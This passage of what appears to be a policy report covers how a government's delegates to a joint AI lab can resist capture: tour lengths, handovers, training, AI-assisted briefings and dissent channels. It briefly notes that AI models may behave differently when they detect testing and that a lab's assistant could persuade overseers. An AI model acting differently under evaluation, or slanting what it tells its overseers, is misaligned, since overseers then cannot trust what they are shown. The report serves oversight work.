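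An officer's average usefulness over her tour peaks when her current usefulness has fallen to that average, because each further month then lowers it. For a = 1 and b = 6, the peak comes after about 3.8 years.

| Learning time a | Independence time b | Best tour | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 years | 3.8 years | 0.52 |
| 1 year | 3 years | 2.6 years | 0.39 |
| 2 years | 6 years | 5.2 years | 0.39 |
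| 6 months | 6 years | 2.7 years | 0.63 |

Doubling both times doubles the best tour length, so the model depends on how the two times compare. The best tour is longer when the work is harder and shorter when social pressure is stronger.

A government that isn't sure of its estimates of a and b can pick a tour of three to five years and lose little if they are somewhat wrong. With a = 1 and b = 6, a tour of either three or five years gives an average of 0.51, and the best possible average is 0.52. Seven years gives 0.47, and ten gives 0.40. With a one-year learning time, ten years would be the best choice only if independence took about 44 years, rather than six, to decay by the same proportion.

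The NRC's reason for choosing ten years still makes sense in the model, because an empty post has a usefulness of zero. If b is six years, the ten-year tour beats the 3.8-year tour once the shorter one leaves the post empty more than 23 per cent of the time. Aird reported that seven of the NRC's resident offices were less than 90 per cent staffed in 2025. That seems milder than a 23 per cent vacancy rate, but the agency's tours were already long.

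Nobody has measured b. It may be long for political loyalties, since the Commission officials' views barely moved in six years, but the New York Fed supervisor's three weeks would make it very short. The learning time, a, is a little better known. If the auditors' one to two years for getting to know a nuclear plant is the time needed to reach 95 per cent of full knowledge, then a is four to eight months, and the best tour is nearer three years than four.

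The model leaves out two effects. A captured officer is still useful for some things, such as reporting that a training run has started, which favours longer tours. But her knowledge goes out of date quickly in AI, so an officer in her fourth year has less of an advantage over a newcomer fresh from other work in the field, which favours shorter tours.

For Norvia, a three-year tour, extendable once by a year, seems about right. Somebody who doesn't rely on the officer's reports should approve the extension. A large drift in her estimates that she can't explain when asked would be a reason to refuse it.

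### Handing over

Rotation leaves posts empty between delegates, and an empty post can do more harm than a captured delegate. The political scientist Matt Malis (2021), in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, studied what happened when American embassies had no ambassador. A government may leave a post empty when relations are already bad, so Malis used vacancies that arose because the State Department moves ambassadors on after roughly three years. Malis found that a vacancy made a dispute between the United States and the host country more likely.

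Malis also argues that diplomats are usually more inclined than their leaders to cooperate with the host country, and that this can make them useful. Countries got into more trouble without them, even though a ministry that saw only their sympathy for the host would call them captured. A lab isn't a foreign power, but a council could also get into trouble if it had to vote after its only trusted adviser had gone home and before her successor arrived.

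The NRC counts the days each post stands empty and what it costs to cover them. Its current guidance for some sites with a single resident inspector, NRC (2026), limits gaps in coverage to ten consecutive working days. In the toy model, a three-month gap between officers lowers the average from 0.52 to 0.49 and lengthens the best tour to about 4.2 years.

Norvia made the problem worse by sending all four of its officers in the same month. When their tours end together, it will have four newcomers, whose average usefulness in the model will be zero. If it had sent one every nine months, the average across the four would never fall below 0.42. The security officer can't do the evaluations officer's job, but she can tell a newcomer whom to ask.

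Staggered rotation has a drawback if newcomers learn deference mainly from their own colleagues, as the New York Fed supervisor's story suggests. Replacing everyone at once would stop officers from passing it on, but it would also lose their knowledge. Staggering is probably worth the risk for most delegations, but a government that finds its whole delegation has become deferential may have to replace everyone and accept a bad year.

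A month of overlap lets an officer introduce her successor and pass on unfinished business. To limit how much her own opinions influence her successor, she could write two handover notes. One would contain facts, such as what the lab has promised, which results are missing and which engineer answers questions honestly. The other would contain her opinions, and her successor would open it after three months, once the successor has filed a new set of sealed estimates and can see where the two of them disagree.

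The best preparation happens before the overlap, away from the lab. If officers arrive with half a year of the learning already done, the average in the model rises from 0.52 to 0.62, and the best tour length falls to 2.6 years because less is lost each time an officer is replaced. Norvia could recruit successors from its comparison group at home, whose members already read the lab's papers without meeting its staff. It would then have to replace a member of that group in the middle of a comparison, so it should keep a sixth person in reserve from the beginning.

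### What they may do afterwards

Norvia's evaluations officer may hope the testing team will hire her. Governments commonly worry that such hopes make overseers lenient, and the same worry applies to IMF directors who can move onto the Fund's staff. Research on American bank regulators suggests the effect is more complicated.

David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used online CVs to trace the careers of federal and state regulators and compare two theories. If banks reward leniency with jobs, regulators should find it harder to move to banks when they are being strict. If banks pay for knowledge of the rules, more regulators should leave during strict periods, because their knowledge is then more valuable. They found that more regulators left for the private sector when agencies were taking more enforcement action,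 which fits the second theory better.

Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that measures of a financial firm's risk fell, on average, after it hired a former regulator. A firm that was collecting on a favour would have little reason to become more careful. The hire needn't have caused the change, since firms that had already decided to become more cautious may have hired regulators for that purpose, but even then the finding suggests that they wanted what regulators know.

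Neither study shows that the hope of a job is harmless, because both report averages, which could hide a few corrupt decisions. If banks pay for knowledge of complicated rules, regulators can also serve themselves by making the rules complicated. A delegate with this motive would favour long, elaborate tests that only a few people can interpret, and would have opposed cutting them to two weeks.

Leniency is more tempting at a joint lab than in banking. An examiner who annoys one bank can work for any of the others, and a reputation for strictness may help her. The Norvian officer has one obvious future employer, and the people who would interview her are the ones whose tests she checks. Other AI companies might hire her too, but she already knows this team, its systems and its city.

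American law bars a senior bank examiner from working for a bank she recently oversaw for one year after she leaves the government. A similar rule could cover the joint lab and its private partners while leaving officers free to work elsewhere in the field. Norvia might choose two years, since a company can more easily keep a job promise for one year than for two, but AI changes so quickly that after two years an officer's knowledge might be of little use to employers. If the ban leaves officers without income, fewer good people will apply, and the NRC lost inspectors over much smaller sums. So the government should pay an officer during the ban if she can't find other suitable work. With four officers on three-year tours, even a two-year ban would mean paying no more than three people at a time on average, and usually fewer.

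A cooling-off period may help a little against cognitive capture, because a delegate whom the lab can't hire right after her posting has less reason to care whether its staff like her.

What a delegate does after she returns home matters more. The NRC went back to a five-year limit on tours in 1988, partly to bring experienced inspectors back to its other offices, but agencies often fail to benefit from that experience. Several of the defence safety board's inspectors resigned at the end of their tours, usually because they didn't want to move back to Washington. The NRC now lets inspectors work remotely for up to three years after a tour so that they don't have to move immediately.

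Norvia should promise its officers a job before they leave. The obvious one is with the three officials who read the delegation's reports, none of whom has worked in an AI lab. A former officer could tell them when a report has left something out. But she could also bring the lab's assumptions into the one office that is supposed to question them, so she should join only after filing the estimates due a year after her return.

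## Training and technical briefing from outside the lab

A resident officer who arrives knowing little about AI testing will learn it from the people she is supposed to check. Her government can teach her first, so that she has something to compare the staff's explanations with. But her teachers will have opinions too, and she may adopt them before she reaches the lab. There is good evidence from American judges that a short course can change the decisions of experienced officials.

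### What a two-week course did to federal judges

From 1976 to 1998, the legal scholar Henry Manne's Law and Economics Center taught economics to sitting federal judges. It paid for the judges' two-week stays at a beachside hotel and invited their families. Pro-business foundations and companies provided much of the money. Manne recalled that he stressed antitrust law when he asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, and that all eleven paid. By 1990 about 40 per cent of federal judges had attended.

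Judges who sign up for such a course may already be changing their minds, so comparing them with judges who never went would prove little about its effect. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) partly avoids this problem because the course had more applicants than places from 1977 until the late 1980s. The centre admitted judges in the order they applied, so the year in which a judge attended depended partly on the queue.

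Ash and colleagues compared judges on the same court who took the course in different years, using about 200,000 appeals court cases and a million criminal sentences. Courts assign cases largely at random, so these judges hear similar ones. If one judge took the course in 1980 and another in 1984, and the first judge's rulings changed more after 1980 than the second's did over the same years, the course is a likely reason.

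After the course, judges used more of the language of economics in their opinions, by about 0.3 standard deviations overall and about half a standard deviation before 1987, when the ideas were newer. They also voted against the federal labour and environmental agencies about 16 percentage points more often. Trial judges sent about 6 percentage points more of the people convicted in their courts to prison, although the course hardly dealt with criminal law. The increase was 8 points for non-drug crimes, but for drug crimes it was smaller and could have been chance. One of the lecturers, Milton Friedman, was a well-known advocate of legalising drugs.

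The evidence is weakest for the effect on votes against agencies. In most versions of the analysis, attending judges' votes had already begun to shift before they took the course, so some may have signed up because their views were changing. The effect on language disappears if the comparison includes judges who never attended. Long-run effects are also hard to estimate with this method, because the judges in the comparison group eventually took the course too.

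The lecturers included liberal economists as well as conservatives, but the liberals mostly taught subjects where politics made little difference. Paul Samuelson usually talked about personal investment, and Orley Ashenfelter about using the weather to predict wine prices. A government that checked only the list of speakers would have thought the course balanced. Asking the participants wouldn't have helped either, since judges appointed by both parties praised it, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

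The judges took up economic concepts but, if anything, used less statistical language than before. They may still have learned something useful, since Ash and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that parties were less likely to appeal against trained judges' antitrust decisions. Norvia's delegates would benefit from a course that taught them to check a claim, but the judges' course seems mostly to have taught them what to look for in a case. Because the economics course also affected sentencing, Norvia should expect a course on AI testing to influence its officers' views on other matters, such as secrecy or speed.

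### A regulator that teaches its own inspectors

The NRC trains its inspectors at its own centre. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Technical Training Center* (2007) traces the centre to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, after which several investigations found that the agency needed to improve its technical training. In 1980 the agency moved this training to Chattanooga, near the Tennessee Valley Authority, and rented time on the Authority's control room simulators. The NRC regulates the Authority's reactors, so its inspectors were learning on equipment owned by a public utility they oversaw. The agency later bought four simulators of its own, one for each manufacturer's type of reactor.

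According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training*, many plant owners once had no simulators and sent workers to train on those run by reactor vendors, where time was limited. If the NRC had done the same, it would have needed a vendor's permission to practise the accidents that the vendor's design made possible.

In 2005 the centre cost about $7.6 million and employed the equivalent of 29 full-time staff. It filled 2,220 course places, at roughly $3,400 each. Despite this budget, seven of its nine written policies were still drafts, six of them after more than ten years. Instructors updated their course materials however they liked, and the auditors thought the materials could therefore leave out recent accidents and faults.

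The agency also planned to hire outsiders to teach its staff about new reactor designs until it had its own experts. It was still working out what training equipment it needed for these designs when Minsk, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Technical Basis for Physical Fidelity of NRC Control Room Training Simulators*, advised it on how closely a simulator had to match the control rooms of advanced reactors. So the regulator depended most on others where the technology was newest, even though reactor designs change slowly. Norvia's officers will likewise have to learn the lab's latest methods from its staff, but they can learn elsewhere how tests work and how they fail.

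The NRC's *Basic Level Training and Qualification Journal* (2025) also requires every new inspector to complete a study unit on objectivity, protocol and conduct. The unit is cheap and worth copying, though telling people to be objective probably doesn't make them so.

### When to train delegates, and in what

Officers should do most of their training before the posting, while they have no colleagues at the lab to defend. Each officer should file her sealed estimates before the course begins and again when it ends, so that Norvia doesn't later blame the lab's staff for changes her teachers caused. The home comparison group should take the same course for the same reason. Short refreshers at home every six months can cover new methods and let officers compare notes with people outside the lab.

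The course should spend the most time on how tests of AI models fail. A test can miss an ability because the testers gave the model too few attempts or the wrong tools, or overstate one because the answers were in the training data. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Officers can practise on openly available models, using tests in which the teacher has planted a fault. These exercises would serve the same purpose as the NRC's simulators, and because each has a right answer, they leave less room for the teacher's opinions.

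Officers also need to practise asking for raw results. If they ask "Can we see the data?", they will usually be shown a chart. It is better to ask for every run of a test, including those the team discarded, with the dates, the number of attempts, the settings and the name of whoever did the scoring. If an officer makes the same request about every test from her first week, people are less likely to take it as an accusation.

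Three Mile Island would be a good past accident to teach. A light in the control room showed that a relief valve had been commanded to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. A delegate who knows this may be quicker to ask what a safety chart measures. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is more recent and closer to her work, but people involved in it will still be arguing about its causes.

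Officers should learn to state probabilities as numbers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Norvia's three officials could misread a report from the lab just as badly.

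### Who should teach

Universities can teach the basics well, and the lab doesn't pay their staff. But few academics have trained a very large model, and some depend on AI companies for money or computing power. Government AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, employ people who test advanced models and know how those tests go wrong. But their access often depends on the companies' cooperation, and they recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the lab.

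Another option is a fellowship, in which an outside body trains experts and pays them to work in government. The United States had a public argument about such fellowships in 2023. That October, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped to create. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay people who work in Congress or the federal government.

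Critics objected to both the fellows' supposed outlook and their funder's interests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to threats to human survival would distract lawmakers from present harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought licences for advanced AI would entrench the leading companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has an interest.

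Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that licensing would burden the largest companies most, and he denied that money motivated the foundation or the people it funded. Senate offices said that senators made their own decisions. Politico also found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, and that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

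Neither side showed whether a fellow had changed a senator's mind, so the dispute is weaker evidence about influence than the study of the judges. The dispute was mostly about who chose the experts and which problems they would bring to lawmakers' attention. Supporters and critics disagreed less about the cause, and both said that Washington had too few technical staff of its own. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported that the five largest technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. The foundation had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

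Open Philanthropy no longer runs its original fellowship, which offered training, mentoring and a placement of 6 or 12 months. Horizon's own placements could last up to two years. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages donors to support the programme, says that every fellow who had finished it stayed in policy or public service. Governments short of experts will welcome this, but it means that a funder's choice of fellows can have effects long after its funding ends. Norvia could recruit someone trained by a fellowship, but it should pay her salary itself.

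No teacher is neutral, so Norvia should choose teachers with different views and balance them more carefully than Manne did. It can list the disputed questions in advance, such as how long testing should last, and give two teachers who disagree equal time on each. A sceptic who lectures only on the history of computing adds no balance. Every teacher should say who pays them. The lab's staff should teach too, because they know their systems best, but they should go last, after the officers have heard from others.

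Norvia's four officers are too few to show whether a course has slanted their views. All twelve governments together could find out, and assigning delegates at random would improve on the judges' queue. Half of the delegates would take a disputed part of the course before their posting, and the other half would take it six months later. If the first half's estimates moved sharply before the second half had taken that part, the governments should ask what the teachers had said.

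### Technical staff at home

Even a well-trained officer will meet claims she can't assess. If she can ask only the lab's staff about them, her training will matter less each month. Norvia can assign two engineers at home to answer her questions without involving the lab. They could work at the national cybersecurity agency, where she might already spend one week a month. They shouldn't belong to the home comparison group, which must not talk to her.

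Outside briefing has to be quick and private. If an answer takes three weeks, the delegate will ask the lab engineer at the next desk. If lab staff can see her questions, they will know what she suspects, and she may stop asking. The statutes should give the outside engineers clearance to see the lab's papers and raw results. Without it, she would be as cut off from her colleagues as METR's evaluators inside Anthropic are from theirs.

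The engineers will also tend to accept the officer's framing, which she may have picked up from the testing team. She should send them the original documents along with her question, and they should sometimes choose for themselves what to examine. If she used to send ten questions a month and now sends none, the government should ask why.

One of the two engineers could also be the council delegate's technical adviser and read each council paper before the delegate hears anyone's opinion of it.

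### Briefings by the lab's own AI models

The lab will probably offer delegates an AI assistant that summarises the lab's documents and answers questions about them. This would save delegates a lot of time, and the staff may offer it out of kindness. But the delegates, who oversee the lab, would then be using a model the lab built to understand whether its models are safe.

AI models are very persuasive in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI who argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. Elite debaters, all semifinalists or better at major international competitions, researched the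 topics for about eight hours each and earned more if they persuaded more. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI models raised it by about 13.

The debaters then trained for about eight more hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved by only about one point, which may have been chance. In another experiment, the AI competed with professional fundraisers to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

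The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to about 50 words a message, down from nearly 300, and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying, as a person would. The researchers changed length and speed together, so they can't say which mattered more. But the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims in an average conversation without the limits and about 12 with them, and across the groups in the study, those that made more claims were more persuasive. Accuracy made little difference, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

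When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is less reassuring for a council delegate, who may vote the week after a briefing, or for an officer who talks to the assistant every day. The participants were also unfamiliar with the subject and had signed up for paid surveys, and a trained officer should be harder to persuade. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who already knew more about an issue, but the AI still persuaded them more than humans did.

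In the policy experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade by providing information. A lab's assistant would presumably be told only to inform, but its answers might look much the same, with dozens of facts delivered faster than anyone could check them. The answers could be slanted even if the lab's staff didn't intend it, because a model trained on their documents would tend to repeat their assumptions.

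Writing with an AI can change opinions even when nobody is arguing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both what these participants wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

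Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, also found that biased AI suggestions changed people's opinions. Their two experiments involved 2,582 people, most of whom didn't notice the bias, and covered topics including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions changed opinions more than reading prepared arguments did, and warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't prevent the change.

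The failure of warnings suggests that a label saying "AI-generated, check before use" will not protect a Norvian officer. A rule limiting how she uses the lab's models has a better chance. She could use them to find documents but not to tell her what the documents mean. The assistant may return passages with page numbers, but it may not summarise them, answer questions about risk, or draft or complete any sentence in her reports to the capital. If she wants a summary, she can write down her own view first and then use a model that Norvia chose and runs on its own machines.

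Following this rule takes time. If each officer has to read 200 pages a week at 20 pages an hour, she will spend ten hours on them, while a summary might take her one. Over four officers, the difference is 36 hours a week, or nearly one full-time job. Norvia's own model would save some of that time, but it may be weaker than the lab's and will have its own biases. A total ban on AI would have greater drawbacks. Some of the models in the persuasion study were more accurate on average than the people, though others were far less accurate, and an officer who falls behind on her reading will end up relying on what the staff tell her.

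The rule also can't stop the staff from writing papers with their own models, and these papers could soon get much longer. Norvia could ask the council to limit papers to ten pages, require a reference to the raw data for each factual claim, and allow two weeks to read them. The page limit would sometimes exclude something important, so the staff should be able to attach longer material as an appendix.

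### A programme for Norvia

Norvia's next officer could take a course of 20 working days before her posting:

| Days | Subject | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | How developers train and test large models | University researchers |
| 5 | How tests fail, and how to ask for raw results | A government AI institute |
| 3 | Past accidents | Nuclear and aviation investigators |
| 2 | Stating and scoring probabilities | A statistician |
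| 4 | Disputed questions | Two teachers with opposing views on each |
| 2 | The lab's own methods | Lab staff |

She would then have three days of refreshers every six months, after filing that half-year's estimates. The refreshers would take 18 days over a three-year tour, bringing her total training to 38 days, about 6 per cent of her working time. The five members of the home comparison group and their reserve would skip the two days with lab staff and take their refreshers on different dates from hers. The council delegate would attend only the six days on probabilities and disputed questions.

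For four officers, the home group and the council delegate, this adds up to 374 days over three years, or about 1.7 years of one person's work. More than half of that is the home group's time. The two engineers at home are a much bigger commitment than the course, at six years of work over the same period. If Norvia could afford only one engineer, it should still hire her before lengthening the training.

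Teaching one officer at a time would be wasteful. The lab's twelve governments have about 48 resident officers on three-year tours, so about 16 new ones arrive each year, enough for two classes of eight. The governments could share the practice exercises and the technical teaching. Each government should choose its own teachers for the disputed questions, because shared teachers could pass the same slant to all twelve delegations.

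With this support, the evaluations officer would have responded differently to the request to cut testing from six weeks to two. She would have sent the testing team's chart to the engineers at home, who would have told her that five clean results are weak evidence. She would then have asked the lab for every run from weeks three to six. The engineers could have picked 50 records at random and, at 15 minutes each, checked in less than two days whether the scoring was sound and whether the model had had the tools it needed. She might still have recommended two weeks, but she could have told the capital what she had checked.

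## Ways for delegates to disagree

Training and outside engineers can help a delegate form her own view, but her superiors may not want to hear it. At the New York Fed, Beim and McCurdy met supervisors who saw problems but kept quiet because they feared their bosses. A dissent channel is a protected procedure for people in that position to send a disagreement past their superiors to someone who must answer it. The State Department, the NRC and NASA have each run one for about twenty years or more.

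### The State Department's Dissent Channel

Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, trace the channel to the Vietnam War. In 1970 more than 50 American diplomats signed a letter to the secretary of state opposing the invasion of Cambodia. After somebody leaked the letter, President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire them all. The official didn't, and in February 1971 the department gave its officers the right to submit a dissenting statement, but didn't say who had to read it. An association of younger officers complained that later instructions still obliged nobody to act. In April 1972 the department made the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary's in-house advisers, responsible for handling the statements.

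The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) lets any employee who is a US citizen use the channel, at home or abroad. The message must concern foreign policy, not personnel or management, and the writer should have tried the ordinary routes first. The planning staff send it to the secretary, the deputy secretary and the under secretary for political affairs, and must acknowledge it within two working days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State’s “Dissent Channel”*. A full reply should follow within 30 to 60 days. The department promises writers confidentiality and forbids reprisals, and its inspector general can investigate abuses.

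Employees sent an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, and a record 33 in 1977. Nobody has published a count of how many changed a policy. Berndt and Holzer think that messages often fed into reviews or shifted the timing of a decision, and that some influenced how leaders saw the same problem years later. Holzer had overseen the channel, so she was well placed to know. But both worked for the department, and the recent messages are still secret, so outsiders can't check their assessment.

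Most of the famous dissent messages failed at the time. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul in Dhaka, let his staff send a telegram protesting against the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. US policy didn't change, and Nixon had Blood recalled. In 2016, 51 diplomats urged air strikes on the Syrian government, but the strikes didn't follow. In July 2021, 23 officials at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. It fell on 15 August, before they had finished leaving. The Kabul message followed the channel's rules and was right, but the department had only about a month to act on it.

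The channel's current state is uncertain. In April 2025 the State Department (2025) marked the sections of its manual on the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum, the younger officers' association, as under review. It did the same for many unrelated offices, so this looks more like a general reorganisation than an attack on dissent. That year the department also began to judge diplomats for promotion partly on their "fidelity" to the government's policy, which is likely to discourage them from using the channel. Hundreds of diplomats and aid officials signed a protest against the closure of USAID, the American aid agency, but the closure went ahead.

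Jeremy Lewin, who had helped dismantle USAID, later became director of policy planning and left in late October 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump's State Department Hit by Exodus of Six Senior Officials Since October* (2026). Anyone who used the channel to object to USAID's closure while he was director would have been writing to an office run by one of the people responsible. Requiring someone to answer objections is worth little if that person made the decision.

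### Differing professional opinions at the NRC

The NRC's procedure is slower and more thorough. Its employees should start by talking to their supervisor. If a document is still in draft, they can formally refuse to concur with it. Once the agency has settled its position, they can file a differing professional opinion.

The NRC (2023) opens this procedure to employees and contractors, but not to its commissioners or their political staff. The person filing states the agency's position, her own, what could happen if the agency ignores her, and what she would do instead. An official screens the filing within ten working days and may try to settle it informally. Otherwise the agency appoints a panel, normally of three experts, and picks one from names the filer suggests. As far as possible, nobody on the panel should have worked on the disputed position. The panel and the filer agree on a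 summary of the issues, so that the panel can't answer an easier question than the one she asked. The panel has 75 working days to report.

The head of the responsible office then decides, and may reject the panel's advice. The goal is a decision within 135 working days of filing, a little over six months. An employee can appeal to the agency's top manager, which adds 77 working days. An employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file for her and relay messages. Supervisors must give her working time to write, and they may not mark her down for it. She must still carry out the decision if she loses.

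Six months is too long for some disputes. In December 2016 a backup diesel generator exploded during a test at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. The reactor's licence allowed it to run for 10 days with one of its two generators broken. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how the owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, and how NRC staff filed formal opinions against the agency's approval. Under the current goals, the permission would have run out long before a decision was due. The agency can move faster when safety requires it, and a late answer may still help the next time a generator breaks, but a dissenter at an AI lab would usually need an answer before the vote.

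People seldom use the procedure. Between 2004 and late 2014 they filed 28 opinions, or two to three a year, and the agency issued 24 decisions, according to the NRC (2014). Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal review, points out that the number of filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Few filings might mean that supervisors settle most disagreements informally, or that people are afraid to file. His review confirmed from the agency's records that answers were slow.

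There is some evidence that staff feared filing. In a 1994 survey, staff described it as "suicidal to your career". By 2015, 77 per cent thought it safe to speak up at the agency, up from 45 per cent in 1998. But about 15 per cent said they wouldn't use the formal procedures, and 82 per cent of those, or about one employee in eight overall, gave fear of the consequences as the reason, according to an internal study released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

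People who had refused to concur with a document reported worse treatment. Three quarters of those who answered a 2013 survey said they got poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 per cent felt that colleagues excluded them from work, and 32 per cent thought the agency had fully considered their views, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). These are perceptions from a small group, and people who lose an argument tend to remember it unfavourably. The agency's inspector general confirmed in 2010 that several filers had received lower ratings straight after filing, but couldn't show that filing was the reason.

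Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that the NRC has intervened at nuclear plants where a smaller share of the workforce was afraid to speak than at the agency itself. The NRC's internal study traced only about five reports of reprisal in three years. Whatever the true number, employees deciding whether to file would be guided by the stories they had heard, and in 2015 a fifth of the staff had heard a story of reprisal within the past year.

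The procedure also takes a lot of expert time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which campaigns for advanced reactors, wants the agency to hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources" and to scale its response to the safety stakes. The group has an interest in faster licensing, but Harrison made the same recommendation after interviewing managers and staff.

### NASA after Columbia

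In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers didn't think the foam could have done serious damage and turned down the request. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but didn't send it to the managers. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way home, and all seven astronauts died.

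The accident investigators counted three requests for pictures and eight missed opportunities to learn more. They also found that managers had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but on this flight they had to show that it was unsafe, and they couldn't without the pictures. Norvia's evaluations officer would face the same reversal if the staff asked her to prove that weeks three to six of testing were necessary.

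NASA then separated its engineers and safety officials from the managers who run each project, so that a project manager no longer controls the budget or career of the person who checks his work. It also added a dissent procedure to its rules for space flight projects. Each team member may agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. A dissenter must believe the matter is serious enough for higher managers to review, and must give technical reasons.

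The two sides then write a joint paper setting out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. The dissenter receives the manager's decision in writing and can appeal it, level by level, up to the head of the agency. The decision also goes into the project's records. In an emergency, the two sides can argue the case aloud and write it up later. The rules call for a timely answer but don't specify a number of days.

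The joint paper is the best idea in the three systems. To write it, the dissenter and the staff have to find out how much they disagree about, and the manager doesn't have to work out which of two incompatible accounts is factually correct. But it could put pressure on a junior engineer who has to negotiate the wording with a senior one.

NASA doesn't seem to know how well the procedure works. Harrison's review, which compared the NRC with other organisations, found that NASA measured its system only through staff survey questions. NASA also offered staff an anonymous option and an ombudsman, an independent official who helps settle disputes. Harrison recommended that the NRC adopt the ombudsman.

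In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off parts of its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained why. They accepted his decision because the crew could have sheltered at the International Space Station if the shuttle were damaged. Discovery flew safely, though that doesn't show they were wrong about the risk. Before the launch, their objection reached the person who had to decide, and he took responsibility for rejecting it.

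### Carmen Segarra at the New York Fed

In October 2011, the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, as one of the specialists it recruited after the financial crisis. It placed her with the team that supervised Goldman Sachs and asked her to examine how the bank handled conflicts of interest. She studied several deals, including the sale of the energy company El Paso to Kinder Morgan, in which Goldman had advised El Paso while owning a large stake in Kinder Morgan.

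The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months. By her account, it did so because she refused to soften her finding that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. In 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on 46 hours of recordings she had secretly made.

The New York Fed rejected her allegations and attributed the dismissal to her performance. Goldman said it had a comprehensive approach to conflicts, and pointed out that she had earlier applied unsuccessfully for jobs there. Her concern about the deals had some basis, since a Delaware judge had criticised Goldman's conflict in the El Paso sale in February 2012, although he let the sale go ahead. The recordings support her claim that colleagues wanted softer wording, but they don't show whether she was also difficult to work with.

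She sued under a federal law that protects employees of bank regulators who report a possible violation of a law or regulation. Judge Ronnie Abrams dismissed the case in April 2014. Segarra had accused Goldman of falling short of a Federal Reserve guidance letter, which the judge held was neither a law nor a regulation. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. Neither court decided whether the New York Fed had fired her for her finding, because the law wouldn't have protected her either way.

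Most of the delegates' disagreements would be matters of judgment. A delegate might think two weeks of testing are too few, for example, even if no rule requires more. If Norvia protected only officers who report a breach of the lab's statutes, its evaluations officer could lose her job for telling the capital the most useful thing she knew. The protection should cover any disagreement she raises honestly and with reasons, even if she turns out to be wrong.

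Segarra also had nobody outside the dispute to appeal to. The people who disagreed with her finding were on the team she was there to strengthen, and her dismissal removed the disagreement from the file.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

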